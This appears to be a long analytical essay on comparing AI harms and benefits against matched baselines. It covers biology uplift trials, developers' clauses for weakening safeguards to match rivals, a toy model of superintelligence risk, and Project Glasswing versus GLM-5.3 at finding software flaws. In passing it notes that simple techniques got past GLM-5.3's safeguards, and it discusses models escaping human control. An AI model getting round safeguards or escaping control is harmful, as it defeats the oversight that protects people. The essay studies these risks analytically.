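Harm exercises do not always have a control group either. In Anthropic's trials of plans for biological catastrophes, all ten participants in April and all five teams in June had the model. But in 2026 Anthropic measured harmful uplift against an internet-only group at least twice, in the virology trial and the chemical exercise, while none of the rice exercises had such a group.

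Anthropic ran these exercises to look for danger, not to argue that the benefits outweigh the risks. It called the June result the strongest sign from any single test that Mythos 5 might be approaching its higher risk threshold for biology. This reverses the inference from the laboratory trial. If a model can stand in for a missing specialist on a beneficial task, it may also do so on a harmful one. Anyone who accepts that reasoning for a large uplift must also apply it to a small one.

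### Internet-only and older-model controls

Anthropic's virology trial for Mythos Preview had a control group with only the internet, which shows what people gain from having an AI model at all, and another with an older model, which shows what they gain from the new release. The graders counted critical failures, out of a possible 18, any one of which would have ruined the whole procedure.

| Group | People | Average critical failures |
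|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |

The control group, six people with only the internet, did significantly worse than the Mythos Preview group, so the new model gives a clear uplift over the internet alone. Plans written with Mythos Preview had on average 2.3 fewer failures than those written with Opus 4.6, but only 1.3 fewer than those written with the older Opus 4.5. The best Mythos Preview plan and the best Opus 4.6 plan each had two failures, so the new model gave no uplift by that measure.

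These comparisons are rough because the groups were small and the Opus 4.5 participants could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. Refusals may also account for part of the gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, since Anthropic mentions removing safeguards only from the Mythos Preview version. In the same card, Anthropic says it measures uplift against what people could do with the tools of 2023, a baseline much closer to the internet-only group than to the older-model groups.

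The older-model group is close to a post-AI baseline, which suits a decision about a single release. Small increases can also accumulate over several releases, and a comparison with the internet-only group captures these because that group is close to a pre-AI baseline. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reports chemical and biological results only modestly different from those of Mythos 5.1. Mowshowitz agrees that each recent step has been modest, but doubts that these methods would catch a sudden jump in advance.

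In the September card, biology experts who had tested both models rated the uplift from Mythos 5.1 as equal to or lower than that from Mythos 5. This finding compares the new model with its predecessor. Most participants in the rice exercise called their task impossible without the model, which is a comparison with having no model at all. Someone who overlooked this difference would mistakenly conclude from the two findings that the release added no danger and made impossible research possible.

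When harm and benefit are both measured against Mythos 5, the added benefit also nearly disappears. Teams did much the same rice exercise with Mythos 5 in June, and the generalists did, if anything, slightly better relative to the specialists then. When both are measured against using no model, the benefit is large, but so is the harmful uplift, since the biology experts' median rating was that Mythos 5.1 saved an expert meaningful time.

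The November exercises show how much the choice of baseline can change a benefit estimate. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the work done with Mythos 5.2 without that model, compared with 8.4 days for the work done with Opus 5.5. If both figures assume no AI help and the exercises were comparable, the benefit of Mythos 5.2 is 15 days of work relative to no AI and 6.6 days relative to Opus 5.5. A harm estimate that uses Opus 5.5 as its baseline should be compared with the 6.6-day figure.

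A single trial could produce matched figures for harm and benefit. Participants would be randomly assigned to use the internet, an older model or the new one, and each group would do a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task and a useful task of similar difficulty. The 2025 laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, according to the essay published by METR. Most of that cost was fixed, and adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place.

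## Company policies that measure risk against a competitor's model

Most leading AI developers publish a safety policy that describes which abilities would make a model dangerous and what safeguards it would then need. Some policies let the developer weaken its safeguards if a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. The reasoning is that people refused by one company will go to the other, so strict safeguards would protect nobody. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) counted thirteen organisations with safety policies. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) compared their models' risk with that of competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly.

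The decision being evaluated is whether to weaken a safeguard. Doing so adds whatever harm the safeguard would have prevented. It also adds benefits, including cheaper and faster releases and help for honest users whose requests the safeguard would have blocked. A rival's less guarded model can reduce both the added harm and the added benefits.

### The clauses in 2025 and 2026

Since April 2025, a clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has allowed the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system that reaches one of the framework's two danger levels, High or Critical, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer, and share information to back this up.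 Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause at once. In August 2026, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to develop the framework further. It was still applying the framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

Anthropic has changed its wording more. Its 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting the government. From October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's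 RSP v3.0*, the early versions still committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July no longer includes the clause about lowering safeguards. Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not promise to follow the recommendations on its own. It may still argue that its models add little to a danger that other companies' models unavoidably pose. If it relies on that argument when the industry's total risk is high, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its judgement, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If it relies heavily on the argument, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate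 oversight body, must approve.

If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it also commits to matching or exceeding their protection, delaying its own models if necessary. A model is "highly capable" here if it can automate AI research or speed it up dramatically. The commitment does not apply if even one of these competitors cannot show that the risk is contained, though Anthropic says it might pause anyway.

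In February 2025 Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed the warning in September. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, the company still considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. It reasons that if similar models have few safeguards, the marginal risk of releasing its own is "likely low". It applies this reasoning to misuse but not to the release of models that might act against their developers' wishes. For protection against theft of the weights, it compares itself with other developers for both kinds of risk.

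Meta had the most demanding test for counting a harm. Under its 2025 *Frontier AI Framework*, a model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Meta has since replaced this policy with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which asks mainly whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe. The older test still applies in one part of the critical threshold, which covers deployments whose risk Meta cannot mitigate. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had evaluated its Muse Spark model under an updated framework before launching it in April.

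Microsoft and Amazon are vaguer. Both measure what a model adds to existing tools, which for Microsoft include open-weight models.

| Company | Comparison with rivals in 2025 | Wording in 2026 | How benefits enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May weaken safeguards, on conditions | Same framework in use in September | Not part of the clause |
| Anthropic | Might weaken safeguards | May cite rivals' risk, with special approval | Must describe them, with no set baseline |
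| Google DeepMind | May adjust security and other protocols | Marginal misuse risk "likely low" if rivals have few safeguards | May justify publishing weights |
| Meta | Counted only harms unique to its model as critical | Mostly asks about a substantial contribution | Lists them when planning a model |

### Why companies want the option

OpenAI argues that a rival's unguarded release limits how far OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce risk. Google DeepMind similarly argues that some protections are worth much less unless the whole industry adopts them. If attackers can easily use an unfiltered model instead, a strict filter still costs money and blocks legitimate questions, but prevents hardly any attacks.

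In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all six companies belong, set out the case for and against a fixed baseline. A baseline fixed at 2023, for example, would be clear and consistent. But it could put a careful developer at a disadvantage, would be hard to sustain without common rules, and would ignore changes in the threat, including some unrelated to AI.

Safeguards can require substantial computing power and delay training. In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored. It had also paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. A company can evidently take such steps without a rule that binds everyone, but this doesn't show that it could continue them for years while rivals did not take them.

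Anthropic makes the more ambitious argument that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen. The argument assumes a benefit that rivals would not supply, which means a low substitution share for benefits. That could be true of some research. But if Anthropic's researchers would do similar work elsewhere, the calculation should include only the research that would be lost.

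A matching clause might also discourage a rival from weakening its safeguards first, since the rival would soon lose any commercial advantage. That could work if both companies prefer strict safeguards, but it would not deter a company that expects to do better when every company's safeguards are weak.

### Did benefits have to be unique?

Meta's 2025 uniqueness test was harder to meet than a test of marginal risk. Suppose a model raises the chance of an attack from 2% to 3%. Its marginal risk is one percentage point, which could be very serious, but the attack might have happened anyway, so it is hard to call the model essential to it. The same is true of a model that raises the chance of finding a new antibiotic from 2% to 3%, so neither the attack nor the antibiotic would count under a uniqueness test.

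Meta applied no such test to benefits. Williams and colleagues observe that it considered potential benefits when deciding how to release models below the critical threshold. A rival's equally dangerous model could therefore keep Meta's model below the threshold, and Meta could then weigh benefits that the rival's model also provided. Meta did not literally subtract unique harms from total benefits, because the threshold and the weighing of benefits were separate steps, but the threshold helped determine whether Meta weighed benefits at all.

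Williams and colleagues also point out that counting benefits could lead Meta to release a model with weaker safeguards, and that other companies that compare themselves with Meta could then weaken theirs. A benefit that Meta counted once would then help justify risks taken by several companies.

Meta's 2026 policy brings the baselines for harms and benefits closer together. Meta used to ask whether a catastrophe was already possible with existing tools, including other advanced models. It now asks whether the catastrophe is possible without general-purpose AI. Meta therefore discounts a harm much less than before when a rival's model could also enable it. It still lists anticipated benefits without requiring them to be unique to its model, and compares them with what other models offer only to identify similar models for its risk assessment.

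Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies still allow risks and benefits to be measured against different baselines. Anthropic must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. It normally assesses the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, which can reasonably be compared with total benefits. If it switches to marginal risk because rivals pose the danger anyway, it must describe the benefits of maintaining its models or of advancing AI further, but it does not have to subtract the benefits those rivals would provide. Google DeepMind may accept weaker security for a model's weights if it judges that the benefits of publishing them outweigh the risks, but it has no test for whether people could get those benefits from weights that are already public.

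Suppose a company's biology filter turns away 100 would-be attackers and 1,000 honest biologists in a year, and 60% of each group get equivalent help from a rival's unfiltered model. Removing the filter would help 40 more attackers and 400 more biologists. If the company leaves out the 60 attackers who would get help anyway but takes credit for helping all 1,000 biologists, it overstates the benefit by a factor of 2.5.

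If nearly everyone could switch to the rival's model, as the companies' reasoning implies, removing the filter would do little harm and little good. It would mainly bring back customers who had gone to the rival. The company would benefit, but the rival would lose roughly as much.

The Frontier Model Forum discussed baselines only for risk. It left open how to weigh benefits against harms, and said that the public should help decide. It also noted that the skills that help people discover drugs can help them make biological weapons. This is a good reason to set the baselines for risk and benefit together, because a rival's model that can help with one of these tasks is likely to be able to help with the other.

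### When a rival's model is a real substitute

Williams and colleagues divide the judgement these clauses require into three steps. The company must establish that the rival's model has crossed a danger threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker than its own, and that matching those weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk.

Companies find it hard to judge whether even their own models need stricter safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them. To judge a rival's model, a company may have to rely on published scores that come from different tests or exaggerate the results. Judging a rival's safeguards is harder still, because developers keep some secret and apply others before releasing a model. Companies can test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025,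 but their policies do not explain how they would make these judgements.

A company under commercial pressure has a motive to overrate a rival model's abilities and underrate its safeguards. One check is to compare these judgments with the company's claims about benefits. If the company tells customers that no rival model can match its own at biology, it cannot consistently tell its safety reviewers that attackers would do equally well with a rival's model.

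For misuse, total risk stays the same only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. Each condition can fail. Attackers may use the most famous model rather than the most dangerous one, so a filter on the famous model stops people who would never have found the alternative. They may also learn what is now possible from news that a company has dropped its filter. OpenAI has promised to announce any change, which helps the public hold the company to account but could also attract attackers.

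Switching is usually easy, but moving from a closed model to an open-weight one can take computing power and technical work. An attacker who already uses the company's product has nothing to set up. If the two models have different strengths, even the 60 attackers in the filter example who had already gone to the rival might gain from having both, in which case the added harm would not be limited to the other 40.

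Accidents are different because those caused by a rival's model mostly add to a company's own rather than replace them. Suppose that, without a certain safeguard, a chatbot gives one user in 100,000 medical advice that seriously injures them. A rival with 50 million users lacks the safeguard, so 500 of its users are injured. If a company with 100 million users removes the same safeguard, 1,000 more people are injured in addition to the rival's 500. The rival's model is a substitute only to the extent that the company's users would otherwise have used it. Any benefit from removing the safeguard, such as useful medical answers it used to block, also reaches those 100 million users and counts nearly in full. The company therefore has to weigh the answers against the injuries almost regardless of what its rival does.

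Williams and colleagues think total risk is even less likely to stay flat when the danger is a model escaping human control. Each additional model adds to the chance of an escape, and several escaped models might exchange code or make each other's behaviour worse. Google DeepMind is therefore sensible to mention other companies' safeguards only when it assesses misuse.

The European Union's Code of Practice, which helps companies comply with the EU AI Act, separates safety measures from security measures. Commitment 5 covers safety measures, which limit what a model does for its users or on its own. Commitment 6 covers security measures, which guard against threats such as theft of the model's weights. According to Williams and colleagues, one of whom was a vice-chair in the drafting of the Code, companies apparently may compare their models with open models when they assess security risks.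 It is less clear whether they may do so for safety risks.

The distinction has some logic. A thief gains little by stealing weights if equally capable ones are free to download, and this argument doesn't assume that the thief would happen to find a particular rival's chatbot. Weaker security also has narrower benefits. It doesn't help ordinary users, so the company must justify it by its savings or by faster research. If the company wants to publish the weights instead, the existing free model reduces the benefit of publication as well as the harm of theft.

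### How small increases add up

Williams and colleagues describe two ways standards could fall. One careless company could weaken its safeguards and prompt the others to follow quickly, or many companies could each make a small change that nobody thinks worth resisting. The Frontier Model Forum calls the gradual version "risk creep".

OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer would limit how far safeguards could weaken. Suppose that three companies' filters each stop 90% of dangerous requests and a fourth company releases a similar model whose filter stops 20%. Under a clause like OpenAI's, the three could lower their rates only to 21%. Without that condition, one of them could go to 15% on the grounds that the difference from 20% was small, the next could go to 10%, and so on. But even with the condition, how low the others can go still depends on the least careful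 company.

Williams and colleagues contrast such policies with European transport, where a new system must be at least as safe as the best existing practice. They doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers. Biologists do sometimes argue that one more laboratory adds little risk if others already handle the same virus, but they work under much stricter supervision than AI developers.

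The forum post that compared AI developers to careless virus laboratories adds that a company can make each increase in risk look smaller by releasing models more often. One release that added ten points of risk might alarm reviewers, while ten releases that added one point each might not. If ten companies each added one point a month, the total would rise by ten points a month. The post suggests that limiting how fast the total rises would make more sense than limiting how much each release adds, but notes that nobody seems to have proposed this.

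Splitting one release into ten steps divides its benefits by ten as well as its harms. Suppose each step adds 1 point of harm and 0.8 points of benefit. A company that compares the two rejects every step, but one that accepts any harm below 2 points accepts all ten and leaves the world a net 2 points worse off. The second company's mistake is to treat a small harm as zero without checking whether the benefit is just as small.

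In practice nobody can measure a difference of 0.2 points, so companies also need to compare the present with a much earlier baseline. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Chen and Alaga recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable. A company that measures harms and benefits from the earlier baseline would have to divide both among all the developers who contributed, or judge the industry as a whole.

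Some companies already use different baselines at different stages. According to the Frontier Model Forum, in 2025 Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline to decide whether a model was dangerous without safeguards, but could consider its rivals when deciding which safeguards to require. Anthropic still suggests the best models of 2023 as the comparison for one of its biological thresholds. An advantage of this arrangement is that the company has to admit a model is dangerous, even if others are equally dangerous, before it can argue that its own contribution is small.

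### What a third developer adds

One reply to the forum post was that developers build advanced AI because they believe their participation improves the odds of a good future, not because the marginal risk is small. The critic answered that the objection was to marginal risk as an official standard, not to anyone's private reasons. The reply still raises a fair point, because a developer that believes it is doing good is making a claim about marginal benefit.

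The invented example of three developers in the same discussion can test that claim. Each developer has an 80% chance of building a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. The first one built has a 10% chance of being safe and otherwise kills everyone. With two developers, the chance that at least one builds a superintelligence is 1 − 0.2² = 96%. With three, it is 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%.

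| Developers | Superintelligence | Everyone dies | Good outcome | None built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 72% | 8% | 20% |
| Two | 96% | 86.4% | 9.6% | 4% |
| Three | 99.2% | 89.28% | 9.92% | 0.8% |
| Two, plus one that is 30% likely to be safe | 99.2% | 82.67% | 16.53% | 0.8% |

The third developer raises the chance of disaster by only 2.88 percentage points, and it might cite this as evidence that its work is nearly harmless. But it raises the chance of a good outcome by just 0.32 points. Because the other two developers provide the same substitution share, 0.96, for both harm and benefit, the added harm is still nine times the added benefit, as it would be for a single developer working alone. If the third developer compared its 2.88 points of added harm with the total 9.92% chance of a good outcome, it would wrongly conclude that it was doing more good than harm.

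The last row shows how a developer could be right to join. Its AI has a 30% chance of being safe, and each of the three developers is equally likely to finish first. By sometimes finishing ahead of a more dangerous rival, it reduces the chance of disaster by almost four percentage points and raises the chance of a good outcome by almost seven. Its entry would reduce the chance of disaster as long as its AI had more than about a 19% chance of being safe. Anthropic's argument about careful developers depends on this case, which is compatible with a matched baseline. But the case assumes that the newcomer does not make the others hurry. If competition halved their chances of building a safe AI to 5%, the risk of disaster would be about 86%, almost the same as before the newcomer joined.

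It also conflicts with weakening safeguards to match a rival, at least if the clause extended to the work that makes the AI safe. If the careful developer fell to its rivals' 10%, it would return to the third row and lose its reason for taking part. Staying slightly more protective, at 11%, would hardly help, because the chance of disaster would still be 88.9%.

After seeing this example, the critic agreed that the original estimate, in which one developer adds between a tenth and a third of the total risk, was too simple when the danger is so large, because if one AI kills everyone, a second that would have done the same adds no further harm. Risks can also be correlated. If all developers use similar technology, they may all succeed or all fail for the same reason, so an additional developer matters less. The same applies to benefits, since developers with similar technology are likely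 to produce similar medicines and software.

The critic also noticed that a danger this large would give a sole developer good reason not to start. In the table, it would face a 72% chance of disaster for an 8% chance of success. Developers would then have a coordination problem, because each would prefer to hold back if it could trust the others to do so, but would see little point in restraint if it expected them to continue. Conditional promises suit this situation, which supports Anthropic's promise to match its competitors if they are all careful. A clause that only allows a company to match careless rivals does nothing to help developers hold back together.

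### What a company changes and what it is responsible for

If each of the three developers is responsible only for the 2.88 percentage points of risk it adds by joining the other two, then together they are responsible for 8.64 points of an 89.28% chance of disaster, and nobody is responsible for the other 80.64 points. The same calculation gives them joint credit for 0.96 points of the 9.92% chance of a good outcome.

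The asbestos case that Williams and colleagues describe has the same structure. A worker was exposed at five mines, and exposure at any two was enough to kill him, so he would have survived only if at least four had taken precautions. A court that asked whether he would have lived if one mine alone had been careful would excuse every mine. Some courts therefore abandon that test when several contributors caused the harm.

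Each mine's owner can truthfully say that precautions at that mine alone would not have saved him. That is the relevant fact when a company predicts the effect of a decision, but it does not settle whether the mine should pay compensation or whether its conduct was acceptable. For those purposes, people may reasonably hold everyone who took part responsible, or divide the responsibility among them. If it were divided equally, each of the three AI developers would be responsible for 29.76 percentage points of the chance of disaster.

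Whichever rule people choose for harms has to apply to benefits as well. Suppose a worker dies at one of five asbestos mines, and he would have died at any of the others too. The mine cannot disclaim his death for that reason and then take full credit for insulating houses, since the other mines would have supplied the asbestos. If it takes credit as one of five suppliers, it also has to accept a share of the blame for the death. Likewise, an AI company that counts itself among the developers who brought people better medicine has to count itself among those who made attacks easier.

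Williams and colleagues suggest that competitor clauses could increase a company's legal exposure. Several companies' models might contribute to one person's injury, for example if someone used them to make sexual images without the victim's consent. If a company had recognised this risk, built a safeguard and then weakened it because a rival had none, it would find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm.

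## Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3: how much a head start is worth

Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start over attackers with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and turn them into working attacks, or exploits, without human help. When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, it let only vetted organisations use it, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The head start ended just under five months later, in late August, when the Chinese developer Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which did almost as well in a test of building exploits.

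Goldstein writes in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* that Anthropic engineers with no security training could ask Mythos Preview to find a way into a system overnight and have a complete exploit by morning. The model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, one of them 27 years old, and 99% of the flaws were still unpatched on the day of the announcement. Goldstein expected rivals to match the model within months, as they usually do.

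About 50 partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, searched their own software. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). They had waited eight weeks longer than the first partners, and that delay is one of the drawbacks of withholding the model.

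### How long attackers had to wait

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones at hacking. It gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. Some were problems a data analyst might solve and others needed an expert. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack simulated company networks on their own. One network takes 32 steps to take over, which would take an expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

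AISI treated the network result as weaker evidence because it covered only a few networks. None had active defenders, as a well-protected company would. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), likewise found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking.

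AISI warned that its result did not predict when open models would match Mythos Preview's unusually large jump. If the usual lag applied, an equivalent open model would arrive between early August and early November. GLM-5.3 came near the start of that period. Z.ai had trained it specifically to find flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, and held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners used it. Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and change the model, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported.

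*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) compared the two models in September. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. That difference is small enough to be chance. Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards but failed against Claude's. They cited a CAISI assessment that ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for hacking ability.

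GLM-5.3 was further behind on other tests. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports that, on an index of hacking ability kept by the research group Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier, before Mythos Preview was announced. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, the firm's best result for an open model, as reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). GLM-5.3 may therefore equal Mythos Preview at building exploits but be worse at long attacks, so the head start on long attacks may have continued after August.

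These lags compare what models can do, but safeguards can stop people from using some of those abilities. When CAISI tested Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, it switched off the safeguards on the American closed models used for comparison. The public versions of those models keep their safeguards, so an open model can add more to what criminals and honest security researchers can do than the lag suggests.

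### Found, reported and patched

Anthropic gave the model to some defenders, its partners, and withheld it from everyone else. The baseline for the access is a world in which the partners had only other tools, so the flaws they found with the model count as a benefit of the access. The baseline for the restriction is a general release, which would have given the model to attackers as well as the partners. The benefit of the restriction is therefore the attacks it postponed and the flaws that defenders fixed before attackers could use them, minus the fixes that excluded defenders would have made.

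In either comparison, the number of flaws people patched matters most. An attacker only has to find a flaw and exploit it, while a defender has to confirm that it is real, report it, write a fix and get users to install it. Until users install the fix, the discovery protects hardly anyone, and GLM-5.3 could help attackers find the same flaw no matter how long ago Mythos Preview found it.

*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's May update, reported that the company's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. The update did not give the total number of flaws the partners had fixed, but it said Palo Alto Networks' latest release had more than five times as many patches as usual.

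More is known about the open-source projects. By May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75. It gave three reasons for the low number. Most reports were recent, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. Several had asked Anthropic to slow down. Later counts show how little the number of patches grew:

| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Patched, by Anthropic's count |
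|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| Early September | 26,153 | – | 421 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 |

The first row combines Anthropic's update with figures that Coopersmith copied to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). The September figures come from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and the November counts of reports and patches come from Anthropic (2026). The November count of possible flaws comes from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), also by Garrity, a persistent critic of Glasswing who works as a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, which published the piece. Anthropic uses several Claude models for these scans, so Mythos Preview did not find every flaw counted here.

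Garrity prefers a lower count of patches, taken from Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws. The ledger showed 202 fixed in September and 217 in November. But Anthropic publishes the details of a flaw only after a waiting period, so some patched flaws may not appear there yet. The larger figures are probably more accurate.

Even so, by September, soon after GLM-5.3's release, open-source maintainers had patched only 1.6% of the possible flaws, compared with about 1% of a smaller set in April. Many of the rest are false alarms or trivial, and Anthropic gave priority to the serious flaws, so the protection was better than these percentages suggest. But most of the flaws an attacker could have found in these projects with Mythos Preview in April were still there in August.

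The need for human review limited the pace. Anthropic said in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), published in October, that it had found over 29,000 possible flaws but had been able to review only about 6,000 by hand. It began offering free scans to maintainers, who would check the results themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 34 reports from Anthropic. He found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities and six described real but minor ones, while nine still awaited assessment, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Checking false alarms takes time that volunteers could spend on fixes.

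Maintainers patched about 21 flaws a week between May and September, and about 26 a week between September and November. At the later rate, another month of withholding would have given them time to patch a little over 100 more. Patching the 4,458 flaws that Anthropic had reported and that were still unpatched would take more than three years at that rate.

### Whether other tools would have found the same flaws

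Some security experts said defenders did not need Mythos Preview. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, security researcher Bruce Schneier rejected the claim that the model was better than others at finding flaws, and complained that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check that claim. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without such models, and that the security firm Aisle said its own system had beaten Mythos in several tests. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. AISI dated the jumps in ability of both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview to April.

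Anthropic conceded part of this in its May update. It said that many public models could already find large numbers of flaws, but not the most sophisticated ones, and that they were worse than Mythos Preview at exploiting flaws. Companies using its public model Opus 4.7 had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Open-source maintainers had patched less than a third as many in seven months, mainly because the companies were fixing their own code and the maintainers' patches took longer to arrange. For companies with staff to write the fixes, a public model was evidently a useful substitute for Mythos Preview.

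The best evidence for the other side comes from Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. If Mozilla searched equally hard both times and the two versions were equally flawed, Opus 4.6 could have supplied less than a tenth of the benefit. But Opus 4.6 dated from February, and in April or May Mozilla could have tried GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7 instead, so the right substitution share is probably higher than a tenth.

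By November, Anthropic had marked 1,654 entries in its ledger as duplicates, about 24% of those it had not withdrawn. VulnCheck takes the duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first, though some may be flaws that Anthropic's own scans found twice. Maintainers had also patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. Both numbers are likely to rise as more people search the same code with better models. In June, VulnCheck expected that other researchers using AI would find many of the flaws in Anthropic's backlog before Anthropic reported them.

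If other tools find the same flaws, Mythos Preview gives both defenders and attackers less of an advantage. Schneier's argument therefore implies that Glasswing is less valuable and an open release less dangerous. Someone who accepts it cannot consistently dismiss Glasswing as publicity and also blame GLM-5.3 for giving criminals something new. Likewise, if Anthropic is right that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what criminals can do, it should also significantly help defenders who previously had only weaker open models.

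The shares may really differ, however, because finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills. Defenders mostly need to find flaws, and they had several tools for that, but fewer models were good at the exploitation that attackers also need. If so, substitutes would have supplied more of the benefit of an open Mythos than of the harm, and Anthropic had good reason to withhold it. But a working exploit also helps a defender prove that a flaw is real and decide what to fix first, so Stenberg would have lost less time if every report had included one.

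### What the early patches prevented

Suppose defenders fixed *F* flaws during the head start and would have fixed a share *s* of them by the same date anyway. If attackers would have exploited a share *e* of the rest, the early fixes prevented the exploitation of *F*(1 − *s*)*e* flaws. The damage from each could have lasted beyond the head start, so preventing it is part of the lasting benefit in the formula for a substitute that arrives later.

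For the open-source projects, *F* was about 421. If all the duplicates are other people's discoveries, they suggest an *s* of at least 0.24. VulnCheck had tracked 442 published flaws that Anthropic discovered and knew of attackers exploiting two, which gives a rough *e* of 0.45%. That is probably too low for this purpose, because many of the flaws had fixes available and attackers would have exploited more of them otherwise. The table also shows the result if *e* is 5%.

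| Share fixed anyway (*s*) | Extra fixes | Exploited flaws prevented if *e* is 0.45% | Exploited flaws prevented if *e* is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 320 | 1.4 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 211 | 1.0 | 11 |
| 0.8 | 84 | 0.4 | 4 |

One exploited flaw can do enormous damage. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use, that would have let an attacker run a convincing copy of a bank's website. Maintainers patched it before Anthropic's May update. Most flaws matter far less. In September, Garrity found that among flaws whose severity both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% serious and the maintainers 51.3%.

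Fixes to the partners' own software could easily outweigh all of this. If the partners fixed half of the 10,000 serious flaws they found in the first month, *F* would be about twelve times as large. Their products also have more users than most open-source projects, and their engineers can push updates directly. An estimate of Glasswing's value therefore depends mainly on how many flaws the partners fixed early in their own software, but the public figures mostly cover volunteers' projects.

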